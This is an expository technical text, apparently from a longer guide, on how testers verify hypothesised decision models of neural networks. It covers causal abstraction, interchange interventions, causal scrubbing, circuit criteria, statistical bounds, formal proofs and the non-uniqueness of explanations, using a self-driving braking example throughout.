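A decision model is a hypothesis about how the network makes decisions, regardless of how the tester obtained it. To verify it, the tester changes a factor included in the model, works out what the model predicts, and runs the network to check the prediction.

### What the tester fixes in advance

"The car brakes when it is approaching something too fast" sounds like a decision model, but nobody could verify it, because almost any behaviour fits some reading of it. An invented example shows what is missing. Suppose a network receives camera images and radar returns and decides whether to brake. The proposed decision model has three variables, each either 1 or 0:

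- O = 1 if there is an obstacle in the car's path
- S = 1 if the closing speed is high, meaning above 8 metres per second
- B = 1 if the car brakes

B := O × S

The car therefore brakes only if there is an obstacle and the closing speed is high. The definitions must be precise enough that two people would assign the same values to the same recording.

The tester also needs a mapping from these variables to the network. O might map to the inputs, through pairs of recordings with and without an obstacle, and S to 40 sixth-layer units found with a probe. If every variable maps to inputs or outputs, the tester can still check the model's predictions but learns nothing about the steps in between. The tester needs a stated range of inputs too, such as dry roads in daylight with closing speeds up to 20 metres per second. Without one, the team can excuse any failed prediction as outside the model's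 scope.

The model must make predictions that could turn out to be wrong, and the test must be able to detect when they are. After finding no functional difference between the circuits they had extracted from language models, Makou and colleagues checked that their tests could have detected one. They trained small networks to either copy the answer from the prompt or recall it from memory, depending on a cue. Removing components confirmed that the two rules relied on different parts of the network, and the tests distinguished the two rules. A team verifying a braking model could check its tests in the same way, using a small network whose rule the team already knows.

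### Causal abstraction

Causal abstraction formally defines what it means for a simple model to match a network. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) gives a general version of this definition. It treats the network as a causal model too, with a variable for every input, unit and output, and equations given by the weights.

An alignment connects the two models. It gives each variable of the decision model its own group of network variables, along with a rule for translating the group's values into a value of that variable. It ignores any units left over. Let N be the network, D the decision model, τ the translation of states and ω the translation of interventions. D is an exact abstraction of N if, for every intervention i in the stated set,

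τ(state of N after i) = state of D after ω(i)

The tester must get the same result from two procedures. The first is to intervene in the network and translate the result into the decision model's terms. The second is to translate the intervention into those terms and run the decision model with it.

Geiger and colleagues illustrate this with an example small enough to check completely. The input is two pairs of shapes, and the correct answer is "true" if both pairs match or neither does. The simple model has one variable for whether the first pair matches, another for the second pair, and an output that compares the two. They built a network of 34 units by hand to follow this procedure. With three possible shapes, there are 3⁴ = 81 inputs. Replacing one intermediate value with its value from another input gives 81² = 6,561 combinations for either variable, and replacing both gives 81³ = 531,441.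 They used code to confirm that the network and the simple model agree on all of them.

Nobody can list every input to a camera, so testers of real systems have to settle for approximate abstraction. To measure it, they choose a way of scoring each disagreement, a probability for each intervention, and a statistic that summarises the scores. The fidelity of a surrogate such as LIME is a special case in which the tester changes only the inputs and compares only the outputs. Geiger and colleagues point out that LIME gives the same explanation for two networks with the same outputs, even if they work differently inside.

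### Interchange interventions and their score

An interchange intervention replaces an internal value from one run of the network with the value from another run. For the braking model it goes as follows:

1. Run the network on a slow approach to a parked van, where O = 1 and S = 0. The car does not brake.
2. Run it on a fast approach, where S = 1, and save the activations of the 40 units that the mapping assigns to S.
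3. Run the slow approach again, overwriting those 40 activations with the saved ones.
4. Work out the decision model's prediction. O is still 1 and S is now 1, so the car should brake.
5. Compare the prediction with the network's output.

Mechanically this is activation patching, except that the tester must predict the result before seeing it.

Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps in which the network and the decision model agree:

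accuracy = (number of swaps with the same decision) / (number of swaps)

If the simple model and the network agree in 940 of 1,000 swaps, the score is 94%. According to *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024), a score of 100% means that the simple model abstracts the network exactly, and a lower score means that it does so approximately. Even with a perfect score on a sample, the two might still disagree on swaps that weren't tested.

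Whether 0.94 is good depends on how often the decision model predicts a change.

| Obstacle in the run that receives the swap | Closing speed before and after the swap | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Low, then high | The car starts braking |
| Yes | High, then low | The car stops braking |
| Yes | The same | No change |
| No | Any | No change |

Suppose half the runs contain an obstacle and, independently, half have a high closing speed. The model then predicts a change in a quarter of random swaps, or about 250 of the 1,000. If S were mapped to 40 units that do nothing, swapping them would never change the network's decision, but the score would still be 0.75. In ordinary recordings, where perhaps one run in twenty contains an obstacle, these useless units would score 0.975, which is higher than 0.94. The tester should therefore separately score the swaps where the model predicts a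 change. If all 60 disagreements are among those 250 swaps, the accuracy there is 190/250, or 0.76.

The 60 disagreements could have several causes. The mapping may be incomplete because other units also carry the closing speed, so the network receives two conflicting values after the swap. The 40 units may carry more than the speed, for instance the distance to the obstacle, in which case the swap changes two things at once. The dividing line of 8 metres per second may also be wrong. The disagreements would then come mostly from runs close to that speed, and the tester could correct the model by moving the line.

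More seriously, the decision model may lack a factor. The network might brake according to the time left before a collision, so that a fast approach from far away does not trigger braking. The disagreements would then mainly involve distant obstacles. Finally, the swap may have put the network into a state that never occurs in service, with images of a slow approach and an internal value for a fast one. Its behavior in that state may reveal little about how it drives. The obvious first step in distinguishing these explanations is to sort the 60 cases by speed, distance, weather and type of obstacle. If all 60 involve pedestrians, the decision model has a dangerous weakness with pedestrians that the overall score of 0.94 does not show.

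The score also depends, sometimes heavily, on which swaps the tester tries. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) points out that the theory does not specify them. In *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, Asiaee (2026) compared a network that reads handwritten digits with a simplified copy that kept 256 of the 512 units in one layer. The two agreed 99.0% of the time when each kept unit had a 10% chance of receiving its value from another image, but only 68.9% of the time when the chance was 50%. The copy was a smaller network, not a readable decision model, but the score works the same way. A tester who reports 0.94 should also report how the swaps were chosen.

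An average may be the wrong summary for safety work. Geiger and colleagues mention an earlier definition that uses the largest disagreement instead of the mean. They also suggest that some input ranges may need a perfectly faithful account while others can tolerate errors. For the braking model, a team might accept 0.94 overall but insist on no disagreements when a pedestrian is near.

### Distributed alignment search

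The mapping to internal units is often the hardest part to get right. Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* warns that researchers who test the wrong alignments may miss real causal structure. A low score can therefore mean that the decision model is wrong or that the tester chose the wrong alignment.

When variables share units, swapping whole units may not isolate any of them. Geiger and colleagues give an example with two units, y₁ and y₂, that encode two yes-or-no variables, x₁ and x₂, in a coordinate system tilted by 20 degrees:

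y₁ = 0.94x₁ + 0.34x₂

y₂ = −0.34x₁ + 0.94x₂

Swapping y₁ changes a mixture of x₁ and x₂. If the tester first rotates the coordinates back by 20 degrees, each new coordinate contains exactly one variable, so the tester can swap each variable separately.

Distributed alignment search finds a suitable rotation automatically. The tester chooses a layer and the number of directions that S may occupy. For a base run with activations h and a source run with activations h*, the swap is

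h′ = h + P(h* − h)

where P keeps only the part of the difference that lies along the chosen directions. The algorithm starts with arbitrary directions, performs many swaps, and compares the network's outputs with the decision model's predictions. It then adjusts the directions to increase the agreement, without changing the network's weights. Geiger and colleagues report that this works on a network trained on the task with pairs of shapes, whose weights gave no hint of the procedure. After a learned rotation, the simple model was an abstraction of the network.

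The search needs the decision model as an input, so it can locate a variable but cannot propose one. It also raises the same score that the tester will report, so the tester should calculate the final score on runs that the search did not use, preferably with different roads and weather. Even then, a flexible enough search can sometimes get high scores for incompatible models. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) treats alignment with a proposed algorithm as necessary but not sufficient for the network to implement it.

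### Causal scrubbing

Interchange interventions test whether the named variables do what the decision model predicts, while causal scrubbing tests whether anything else affects the behaviour. The method, described in *Causal Scrubbing* by the research organisation Redwood Research, is based on the observation that an explanation implies which activations a tester can replace without affecting the behaviour. If the braking model is right, the tester can replace the values of the units for S with those from any other run with the same S, even one on a different road with a different obstacle.

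The procedure starts at the output and works backwards. For each part of the network that the hypothesis includes, the tester picks a random run in which the matching variable has the same value and uses the activations from that run. For parts the hypothesis leaves out, the tester uses activations from any random run. By the end, the tester has replaced nearly all of the network's activations, but the decision should stay the same as long as O and S do.

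A common score is the share of performance that survives:

share recovered = (L_random − L_scrubbed) / (L_random − L_original)

L is the loss, or average error on the task. L_original is the loss of the unmodified network, L_scrubbed is the loss after scrubbing, and L_random is the loss when the outputs are unrelated to the inputs. If these are 0.10, 0.22 and 0.70, the share recovered is (0.70 − 0.22)/(0.70 − 0.10), or 80%. The missing 20% suggests that braking also depends on something the hypothesis treats as irrelevant, or that the units for S encode more than whether the speed is high.

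Causal scrubbing helped Redwood Research refine explanations of a small language model that continues repeated sequences and a network that checks whether brackets balance. But Geiger and colleagues point out that scrubbing uses the simple model only to choose matching runs. The tester never changes a variable in the simple model or compares the two models after a change. A braking model with the right variables but the wrong formula could therefore pass. For example, replacing B := O × S with any other formula for B would not change the result of scrubbing the units for O and S. A decision model for certification also needs interchange interventions, because the tester wants to predict the effects of changes.

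### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Some hypotheses only name the parts of a network that produce a behaviour. These parts are called a circuit, and researchers usually test it against three criteria from *Interpretability in the Wild* by Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022). Let M be the whole network and C the circuit. F(X) is the average strength of the behaviour when only the parts in X work normally and everything else receives replacement values. M∖K is the network without the parts in K.

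A circuit is faithful if it behaves like the whole network:

faithfulness gap = |F(M) − F(C)|

It is complete if it also resembles the network when both lose the same parts, for every set K of parts in the circuit:

completeness gap = |F(M∖K) − F(C∖K)|

It is minimal if every part v makes a difference. For each v there must be some set K of other parts in the circuit for which this number is large:

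contribution of v = |F(C∖K) − F(C∖(K ∪ {v}))|

Wang and colleagues studied how GPT-2 small, a language model with about 124 million weights, completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". They measured how much higher the network scored "Mary" than "John". The average difference was 3.56 for the whole network and 3.10 for the circuit they proposed to explain the behaviour, so the circuit preserved 87% of the effect. When they disabled the attention components that normally supply the name, other components compensated for much of the loss.

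The completeness criterion is needed because of these backups. Suppose the braking network normally gets the closing speed from the camera and uses the radar only when the camera value is missing. A circuit with only the camera path is perfectly faithful in clear weather. If the tester removes the camera path from both the circuit and the full network, the circuit stops braking but the network still brakes, so the completeness gap is large. A tester who had checked only faithfulness would wrongly predict that the car fails to brake in fog. Testers can rarely check every subset K, because a circuit with 20 parts has 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, subsets, so researchers try random ones or search for those that produce a large gap.

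Asiaee's results on the same sentences show how little a faithfulness score can reveal about completeness. He ran GPT-2 small on altered sentences, restored the original activations in selected attention components, and calculated

recovery = (F_patched − F_altered) / (F_original − F_altered)

limited to between 0 and 1. Restoring 3 components recovered 96.4% of the effect, and restoring 13 recovered 97.2%. By this score the circuits are nearly the same, although the smaller one leaves out most of the components that Wang and colleagues needed for their explanation.

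Barez and colleagues use ratios instead of differences and call a circuit faithful only if it is both sufficient and necessary:

sufficiency = F(C) / F(M)

necessity = 1 − F(M∖C) / F(M)

They report that circuits typically explain 60% to 80% of the variance in a behaviour, and are rarely small, sufficient and necessary at once. They also use "completeness" to mean the share of a behaviour that the explanation accounts for, which differs from the definition above. A tester who reads that a circuit is "90% complete" has to find out which definition the team used.

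All these scores depend on the replacement values. Suppose the braking score is the sum of two internal values: u, which is 6 in a fast approach, and v, which is 4 in every run. The circuit contains only u. Replacing v with zero lowers the score from 10 to 6, so sufficiency is 0.6. Replacing v with its average keeps the score at 10, so sufficiency is 1. The average seems fairer here because v carries no information about the situation. But if v were 0 in half the runs and 8 in the other half, its average of 4 would never occur, and later layers might respond to it unpredictably. Taking v from a randomly chosen run avoids values that never occur, though v may then be inconsistent with the other activations. Testers can calculate the scores with several kinds of replacement, and a conclusion that holds for only one of them is weak.

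### Statistical tests

A single score also doesn't show how much of the result is due to chance. In *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, Shi and colleagues (2024) turned the criteria for circuits into formal tests of whether the circuit preserves the network's behaviour, whether the behaviour is confined to the circuit, and whether the circuit contains unnecessary connections. To test for confinement, for example, they remove the circuit and check whether the remaining network's output is still statistically related to the original output.

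The tests covered six published circuits. The synthetic ones, which had been deliberately built into the network, matched the ideal well. The circuits discovered in trained networks met the criteria to varying degrees. One, which completes the documentation of computer code, passed the test for unnecessary connections. Two others could lose 20% of their connections with little effect on how well they approximated the network. In a decision model, redundant connections would become causes that the system does not really depend on.

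For interchange accuracy, Asiaee gives a simple margin of error. With n swaps, chosen in advance and drawn at random, the true accuracy lies within

√(ln(2/δ) / (2n))

of the measured one with probability at least 1 − δ. For 1,000 swaps and 95% confidence, this is about 0.043, so a score of 0.94 means somewhere between 0.897 and 0.983. Each swap has only two results, agreement or disagreement, so the tester can also use an exact binomial interval, which is narrower here, at roughly 0.92 to 0.95. To reach a margin of 0.01 with the simple formula, the tester needs about 18,400 swaps.

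The formula is invalid if the tester keeps checking the score and stops when it looks good. Asiaee also gives intervals that stay valid however often the tester checks. The simplest of these more than doubles the margin at 1,000 swaps, to about 0.095. A more elaborate version narrows the interval when the results vary little. In the experiment with digits and gentle swaps, the elaborate version needed 64 swaps to establish that the simplified copy's accuracy was at least 0.90, compared with 1,141 for the simple version.

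Testers also tend to look harder where they have found failures. If the first disagreements involve pedestrians, a good tester will try more cases with pedestrians. A plain average over the enlarged sample will make the decision model look worse than it is. Asiaee's correction multiplies each result by the probability of choosing that swap under the original plan, divided by its probability under the new one. Concentrating on likely failures made them easier to find, but it doubled the number of swaps needed to certify an already accurate model.

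Narrow intervals do not help if the score measures the wrong thing. Asiaee distinguishes estimating a score reliably from establishing that the chosen model captures the causal structure, and his method does only the first. A team could precisely measure an accuracy of 0.975 for 40 units that are unrelated to closing speed.

### Benchmarks and evaluation frameworks

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) created *MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, to compare methods on equal terms. It covers four tasks and five language models, the largest with 8 billion weights. One part scores methods for finding circuits by measuring faithfulness at a series of circuit sizes, so a method gets no advantage from keeping most of the network. The other part uses interchange interventions to score methods for locating a named variable inside the network.

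Distributed alignment search did best at locating variables on MIB, and the features from sparse autoencoders did no better than ordinary units. The comparison is slightly uneven because distributed alignment search is trained using the decision model's predictions and sparse autoencoders are not. Makou and colleagues report that EAP-IG-inputs, a gradient-based method, has the best average score for finding circuits. A good result on MIB is a reason to try a method, but it does not verify any particular decision model, and none of the benchmark's tasks involves driving or flying.

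Barez and colleagues propose a broader framework with five dimensions, each with its own formulas.

| Dimension | One of the measures |
|---|---|
| Attribution faithfulness | Correlation between the importance a method gives each part and the effect of replacing that part |
| Completeness | Share of inputs on which replacing the named parts has a meaningful effect |
| Stability | Similarity of the results when the analysis starts from different random seeds |
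| Causal validity | Necessity, sufficiency, and the share of the total effect that falls on the intended behaviour |
| Human interpretability | How much better people predict the network's behaviour when they have the explanation |

They advise comparing the named parts with the same number of randomly chosen parts, which would have exposed the 40 useless units in the braking example. They also want researchers to report all five dimensions and the cases where an explanation fails.

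The last measure is the closest to what a tester needs:

utility = P(correct prediction with the explanation) − P(correct prediction without it)

If engineers predict 70% of a car's decisions correctly without the decision model and 90% with it, the utility is 0.20. A decision model can have excellent interchange accuracy but no utility, for instance because it uses variables that engineers cannot judge from the scene. Measuring utility takes many people and a lot of time, and the result may depend on who takes part. Barez and colleagues set no pass mark for any dimension and acknowledge that thresholds may lack a theoretical basis and need calibration. A certifier would therefore have to decide what score is good enough for each use.

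After retraining the network, the team needs to check the decision model again. A test by Sun and Toneva may reduce this work, because it checks whether two networks work in the same way without requiring a description of how either works. They make variants of each network by altering parts that do not affect the behaviour, then check whether the two sets of variants can be told apart by their internal activations. On the task with Mary and John, the average score was 0.13 between two families of language models that earlier studies had found to use different circuits, compared with 0.73 and 0.92 within the families. The test still requires knowing which parts do not affect the behaviour. If it also worked for driving networks, a low score after retraining would be a sign that the team should verify the decision model again.

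### Formal proof

Sampled tests always leave gaps between the samples. A formal proof covers every input in a stated range. Suppose, as a toy example, that a network computes

y = 2 × max(0, v − 5) − d/10

and brakes if y is above zero, where v is the closing speed and d the distance. For speeds from 10 to 20 and distances from 0 to 50, the first term is at least 10 and the second is at most 5. Therefore y is at least 5, and the network brakes everywhere in that range. The argument takes two lines and no test runs.

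Real networks are harder to check because each unit of the form max(0, …) can be on or off. Once it is known which units are on, the network is a linear formula that a computer can check quickly. But 300 units have 2³⁰⁰ possible combinations, about 2 followed by 90 zeros. Programs called solvers reduce the work by calculating limits on each unit's value, which rule out most combinations, and by splitting a unit into its two cases only when necessary.

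Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) demonstrated this in *Reluplex* on networks for ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. There are 45 of these networks, each with 300 hidden units and about 13,000 weights. Each network receives five numbers, such as the distance to the other aircraft and the speeds of both, and recommends a weak or strong turn to the left or right, or no turn. The solver proved that one of the networks always advises a strong right turn when another aircraft is near and approaching from the left, with exact limits for "near" and "from the left". When checking another property, the solver found an input for which a network gave the wrong advice.

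These proofs need no decision model, because the solver works directly from the weights and the team only has to state the property. If a proof covers everything a certifier wants to know, nobody has to explain how the network decides. However, each property needs its own proof, and a proof doesn't cover situations outside its range. Large networks are also harder to verify. Katz and colleagues showed that the problem is NP-complete, which means that no known algorithm is fast in every case. Solvers have since handled some image networks with over 100 million weights, but mainly for very small changes to individual pictures.

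For a system with cameras, stating the property is as difficult as proving it. Limits on five numbers are enough to define "another aircraft is near and to the left", but there is no similar definition of "a pedestrian is ahead" in terms of pixels. A solver can prove that the decision stays the same when every pixel of one photograph changes by up to 1%, but this proof does not cover the same pedestrian in a different coat.

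Decision models can make some proofs shorter. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. They trained small transformers to output the largest number in a short list. Lists of four numbers from 0 to 63 give 64⁴ = 16,777,216 possible inputs, and the crudest way to prove accuracy is to run them all. But the transformer works in two understandable steps. It gives more attention to larger numbers, then outputs a copy of the number that gets the most attention. Calculating the worst case for each step separately takes far fewer calculations than running every list.

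The researchers wrote 102 proof strategies and applied them to transformers from 151 random seeds. Shorter proofs seemed to require more understanding of the mechanism, and more faithful understanding led to stronger guarantees. A wrong explanation produces a weak guarantee, such as a proven accuracy of 40% for a network that is nearly always right. It cannot produce a false guarantee, because the calculation uses the real weights and allows for everything the explanation fails to cover. The strength of the guarantee therefore measures how good the explanation is, without anyone having to choose swaps or replacement values.

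The main obstacle is the part of the network that the explanation does not cover. Its effects look like small random errors that mostly cancel out in practice, but a proof has to allow for the worst case, in which they all add up. These worst-case allowances compound from one step to the next and can make the guarantee worthless. The transformers in the study had a single layer and fewer than 10,000 weights, while recent driving networks that produce written explanations have billions.

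## Why several different models can pass the same checks

Several different decision models can pass all the checks described so far. A model is identifiable if it is the only one consistent with the available evidence. The term comes from statistics, where a constant is identifiable if the data could determine its value. The developers' recordings from kerbed roads did not make their model identifiable, because they determined only the sum of three constants.

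Certification depends on identifiability because two models that give the same results on every test can give different results in an untested case. With two factors, the end of the road (E) and the rise in the ground (R), a rule for the car must cover four situations, so there are 2⁴ = 16 possible rules. Recordings from kerbed roads show what the car does in two of these situations, which leaves four possible rules.

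| Surviving rule | At a cliff (E = 1, R = 0) | At a hump (E = 0, R = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| A := E | turns away | drives on |
| A := R | drives on | turns away |
| A := E × R | drives on | drives on |
| A := max(E, R) | turns away | turns away |

Exactly half of the rules that fit the tests predict that the car will drive off the cliff, a situation the tests did not cover. The same split occurs for any untested situation and any number of yes-or-no factors, because each rule that fits the tests can be paired with another that differs from it only in that situation. The tester therefore needs further grounds for excluding rules, and analysing the network's internals ought to provide them.

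### Counting the explanations of a small network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) counted how many explanations of a network's behaviour can pass the same checks. They trained networks small enough for a computer to list the candidate explanations. Each explanation consisted of an algorithm and the place in the network where it runs. They called two explanations incompatible if both met the same standards for the same behaviour but differed in the algorithm or the place.

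Their first network computed "exclusive or" (XOR), which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. It had two hidden layers of three units each. The researchers searched for explanations in two ways:

- Starting from circuits, they ran every possible sub-network on its own and kept those that made no errors. They then looked for ways to label each unit with a logic gate, such as AND or OR, that matched its activations.
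- Starting from algorithms, they took two ways of computing XOR from simpler gates and searched for units that could hold the intermediate results. They kept the placements with an interchange intervention accuracy of 100%.

Neither search produced a unique answer.

| What might have been unique | What they found |
|---|---|
| The circuit | 85 circuits with zero error |
| The interpretation of a circuit | 535.8 per circuit on average, or 45,543 in all |
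| The algorithm | Both candidates aligned perfectly |
| The place where an algorithm runs | 159 perfect placements for the two candidates together |

They then trained many more networks, with two to five units per hidden layer. As the layers grew, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect placements rose from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation, and fewer than 2% had exactly one placement. The circuit counts are too low because the search covered only circuits that left out more than 30% of the network.

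Training one network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but only up to about four gates. A larger network that told handwritten zeros from ones also had multiple explanations. Its last few layers, which were small enough to search, contained 3,209 valid circuits.

The totals exaggerate the disagreement. For one XOR network, four of 56 candidate algorithms aligned perfectly, and the paper lists all four. Two of them, "at least one input is 1, and not both" and "not (both or neither)", are the same algorithm, because they use the same units and differ only in which activations count as 1. Another adds a redundant step. However, either of two units could hold the value "at least one input is 1", and both options passed the checks. That would matter to a tester predicting what happens when one of the units fails.

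Ignoring noise, XOR has only four possible inputs, and all the explanations agree on them, so even a wrong explanation would predict the network's output correctly every time. A self-driving car has far more possible inputs, so explanations that agree on the tests may predict different behaviour on the road.

### Mappings that can fit anything

Distributed alignment search maps activations to a decision model's variables with a rotation, which is a linear mapping, but the definition of causal abstraction also allows much more complicated mappings. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if the mapping may be arbitrarily complex, any algorithm aligns perfectly with any network under five conditions:

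1. The possible inputs form a list, even if it is infinite, as texts and digital images do.
2. Different inputs produce different activations at every layer, so the network loses no information about the input.
3. At every layer, some set of activations produces each possible output.
4. The network has enough units, in a suitable order, to hold the algorithm's variables.
5. The network solves the task.

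Under the second condition, the activations at any layer uniquely identify the input, so a complex enough mapping can recover the input from them and calculate the algorithm's variable itself. After a swap, the mapping can set the activations to values that produce whatever output the algorithm requires. The third condition guarantees that such values exist. The researcher then attributes to the network a computation that the mapping performs.

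The fifth condition ensures that the algorithm and the network give the same outputs on ordinary inputs, so the theorem concerns different accounts of the steps between input and output. If all the inputs come from kerbed roads, Model 1 (the car responds to the road's end) and Model 2 (the car responds to the rise) both qualify.

Sutter and colleagues tested this on Pythia, a family of language models, using the sentences about Mary and John. Their algorithm had one internal variable, the order in which the names appear, and their mapping was a small reversible neural network. They tried four models with 31 to 410 million weights, and only the two largest learned the task. Yet the algorithm aligned perfectly with all four when their weights were still random. On the task with two pairs of shapes, a complex mapping also reached over 80% accuracy on an untrained network.

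The theorem proves only that a perfect mapping exists, not that anyone can find it from limited data. When the test sentences used names that had not appeared in training, the learned mapping scored poorly. One algorithm for the pairs task, which begins by copying the first item, scored about 50% with every mapping. Sutter and colleagues think their mapping network was too small for this algorithm. In practice, a high score still rules out some models, but a tester cannot tell how many without knowing how flexible the mapping was.

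### The subspace illusion

A simple mapping can also mislead. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed how with a network of three hidden units:

h₁ = x, h₂ = 0, h₃ = x

y = 0 × h₁ + 2 × h₂ + 1 × h₃

The output y always equals the input x, and the signal passes through h₃. The unit h₁ varies with the input but is disconnected from the output. The unit h₂ could affect the output but is dormant, because it is always zero.

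Suppose the input is 1 and a researcher patches in values from a run with input 5, but only along the direction that mixes h₁ and h₂ equally. The hidden values change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. This happens because the variation in h₁ has activated h₂, creating a path that the network never uses. Makelov and colleagues call this an interpretability illusion, because the researcher seems to have found where the network stores x.

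They found a similar case in GPT-2 small, again with the sentences about Mary and John. They measured how much of the network's preference for the correct name a patch removed, so 100% means no preference remains. Replacing all the activations inside one layer gave −8%, so the preference grew slightly. Replacing a single direction in the same layer, found by distributed alignment search, removed 46.7%. When they took away the part of that direction that cannot affect later layers, the effect fell to 13.5%. A direction in the residual stream, the running total that all layers read and add to, passed a similar test, where its effect fell only from 140.7% to 127.5%.

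In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion" and regard such directions as facts about how networks represent information. They point out that the suspicious direction in GPT-2 changed the predicted name in at most 4.2% of cases, although the network gets 91.6% of the sentences right. By their standards, the search had failed to find anything. Makelov and colleagues had defended their measure by arguing that several components often share a signal, so one component can matter without changing the answer on its own.

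Wu and colleagues also applied the test to h₃, the direction that Makelov and colleagues consider genuine. When they removed its disconnected part, the patched output fell from 5 to 1.8, so the test would wrongly reject h₃. But the patching formula requires a direction of unit length, and the one they used was shorter. At unit length, the output is 5 again. The supposedly illusory direction also gives 5, because in a network with one output, removing the disconnected part of any direction leaves the same unit-length direction. The three-unit network is therefore too small to show whether the test works, and the results from GPT-2 are better evidence.

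The three-unit network shows why part of the activations can have a larger effect than expected. Patching along the difference between h₁ and h₂ lowers the output by 4. The three perpendicular directions therefore have effects of +4, −4 and +4, which add up to 4, the effect of replacing all the hidden values. *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) proved that the effects of perpendicular directions approximately add up to the full effect in any network. One part has a larger effect than the whole exactly when the other parts together move the output in the opposite direction.

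One study found that the usual training objective for distributed alignment search favours parts of a model where patching has a larger effect than replacing the entire input, because the objective keeps rewarding larger effects. On a film-review task, patching a single learned direction in the last internal state of six small language models had 2.0 to 4.8 times the effect of replacing the entire input. Most of the excess disappeared when the search was trained to match the effect of replacing the entire input.

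A tester can therefore compare the effect of swapping along a learned direction with the effect of swapping the entire state at the same place, which requires no training. If the full swap has no effect and the learned direction has a large one, as in the GPT-2 layer, the decision model probably describes a path that the network does not normally use. A larger effect from the learned direction is not enough to prove this, because even the residual-stream direction that Makelov and colleagues trust had a larger effect than a full swap there (140.7% against 123.6%).

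### Different circuits for the same computation

Different explanations may also describe the same mechanism. To investigate this, Makou and colleagues extracted 75 circuits from five language models, all for the task of continuing a repeated sequence. They divided the vocabulary of word fragments into four bands, from rare to common, and added a mixed group for comparison. They then ran the circuit search three times per group on each model.

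The circuits differed between bands, and those for rare fragments were larger. These differences don't show that the models have separate mechanisms for rare and common fragments, because connections that appeared only in one band's circuits also improved performance on the others. In all but the smallest model, the connections shared by most bands recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Internal values from one band also worked in place of those from another.

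Repeated searches within one band also gave different circuits, so the differences came largely from the search. When several connections can do the same job, tiny differences in the inputs determine which one the algorithm keeps. The usual, more lenient way of scoring circuits hides this.

The negative result is credible because the same tests distinguished the two rules in the team's purpose-built networks. However, the tests could have missed accuracy differences smaller than about 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points, depending on the model, and the team did not test individual features within components. A smaller study of subject–verb agreement gave similar results.

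Two teams that analyse the same car and find different circuits may still agree about how it decides. They can check by testing each circuit on the other team's inputs, keeping only that circuit's connections. Makou and colleagues also suggest repeating the search and keeping the connections found in most runs.

### Ways to narrow the choice

One response is to allow only simple mappings, such as linear ones. In the Pythia experiments, the accuracy of linear mappings followed the network's own ability much more closely than the accuracy of complex mappings did, so this restriction excludes many absurd alignments. But it may also hide real structure, since researchers have found information that networks store nonlinearly. It does not guarantee a unique answer either. The misleading direction in GPT-2 came from a linear mapping, and in the XOR network that Méloux and colleagues list in full,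 each variable corresponded to a single unit. A tester can at least measure how much the mapping contributes to the score by fitting the same kind of mapping to an untrained copy of the network. If the untrained copy scores nearly as well, the trained network's score is not evidence for the decision model.

Méloux and colleagues also suggest requiring an explanation to satisfy several different criteria. This works best when the checks detect different faults. Swapping the whole state reveals inflated directions, testing on an untrained copy reveals mappings that are too flexible, and testing on unfamiliar inputs reveals mappings that have memorised their training data. Méloux and colleagues applied their two searches separately, so it is still unclear how many explanations would pass a combination of checks. Checks that all use the same recordings, such as those from kerbed roads, can also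 miss the same faults.

A different kind of check compares the network with others whose algorithms are known. Sun and Toneva calibrated their test on six hand-written algorithms that decide whether ten numbers are a rearrangement of 1 to 10, and built 100 networks for each. Networks with the same algorithm scored as highly similar. The average similarity score was 0.43 among the four algorithms that sort the numbers, and 0.01 between those four and the two that count them. A tester might build a small network for each rival decision model and see which one the real network resembles, but Sun and Toneva did not try this on machines that drive or fly.

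Preferring the simplest model is less helpful. It is a reasonable way to choose which model to test first, but not to decide which one is true. In experiments by Méloux and colleagues, simplicity did not single out one explanation, and they see little reason to reject an explanation because it needs one more unit. The models A := E and A := R are equally short. Simplicity also depends on the vocabulary used to express the model. "The ground rises" and "the road ends" are both short in English, but a car with a laser scanner may need only a simple calculation to detect the first and a complicated one to detect the second.

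### Accepting a model that predicts well enough

The remaining response is to accept any model that predicts well enough over the stated operating conditions, rather than require a unique one. Méloux and colleagues describe this as the pragmatic position. It suits testers best because an authority accredits a model for a particular use. If all the surviving models make the same predictions throughout that use, as they do for XOR, the authority does not need to know which one is right.

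The difficulty is to establish that a model does predict well enough. If a model is wrong in a share q of situations, the probability that it survives n randomly chosen tests is

(1 − q)ⁿ

Suppose one road edge in a thousand is a cliff and the team wrongly believes Model 1. Model 1 has a 37% chance of passing all of 1,000 random tests at road edges, and the team would need about 3,000 tests to reduce this chance to 5%. It would need far fewer if it chose tests for which the competing models predict different results.

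A model may also stop predicting well when conditions change. In a mountain district where one edge in five is a cliff, the model that was right at 99.9% of edges is right at only 80%. The car may still be within its stated operating conditions. "Paved two-lane roads, dry, in daylight" covers both a kerbed suburb and a mountain pass, because whoever wrote the description did not know that kerbs mattered. Language models provide real examples. The mapping that Sutter and colleagues trained failed on new names, and Makou and colleagues cite a 2024 study by uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso in which the published circuit for the Mary-and-John task failed on some ordinary inputs.

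A tester can reduce this risk by keeping all the surviving models and relying only on the predictions they share. The four rules for the car give the same predictions on open road and at kerbed edges, so a certifier could permit driving there without deciding which rule is correct. Their predictions differ at cliffs and humps, so the team must run more tests there or keep the car away. But this method protects only against models that somebody has written down. None of the four rules includes the painted line, for example. If the car follows that line, it may drive over a kerb where the paint has worn off, although all four rules predict that it will turn away.

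## Validating the model in realistic conditions

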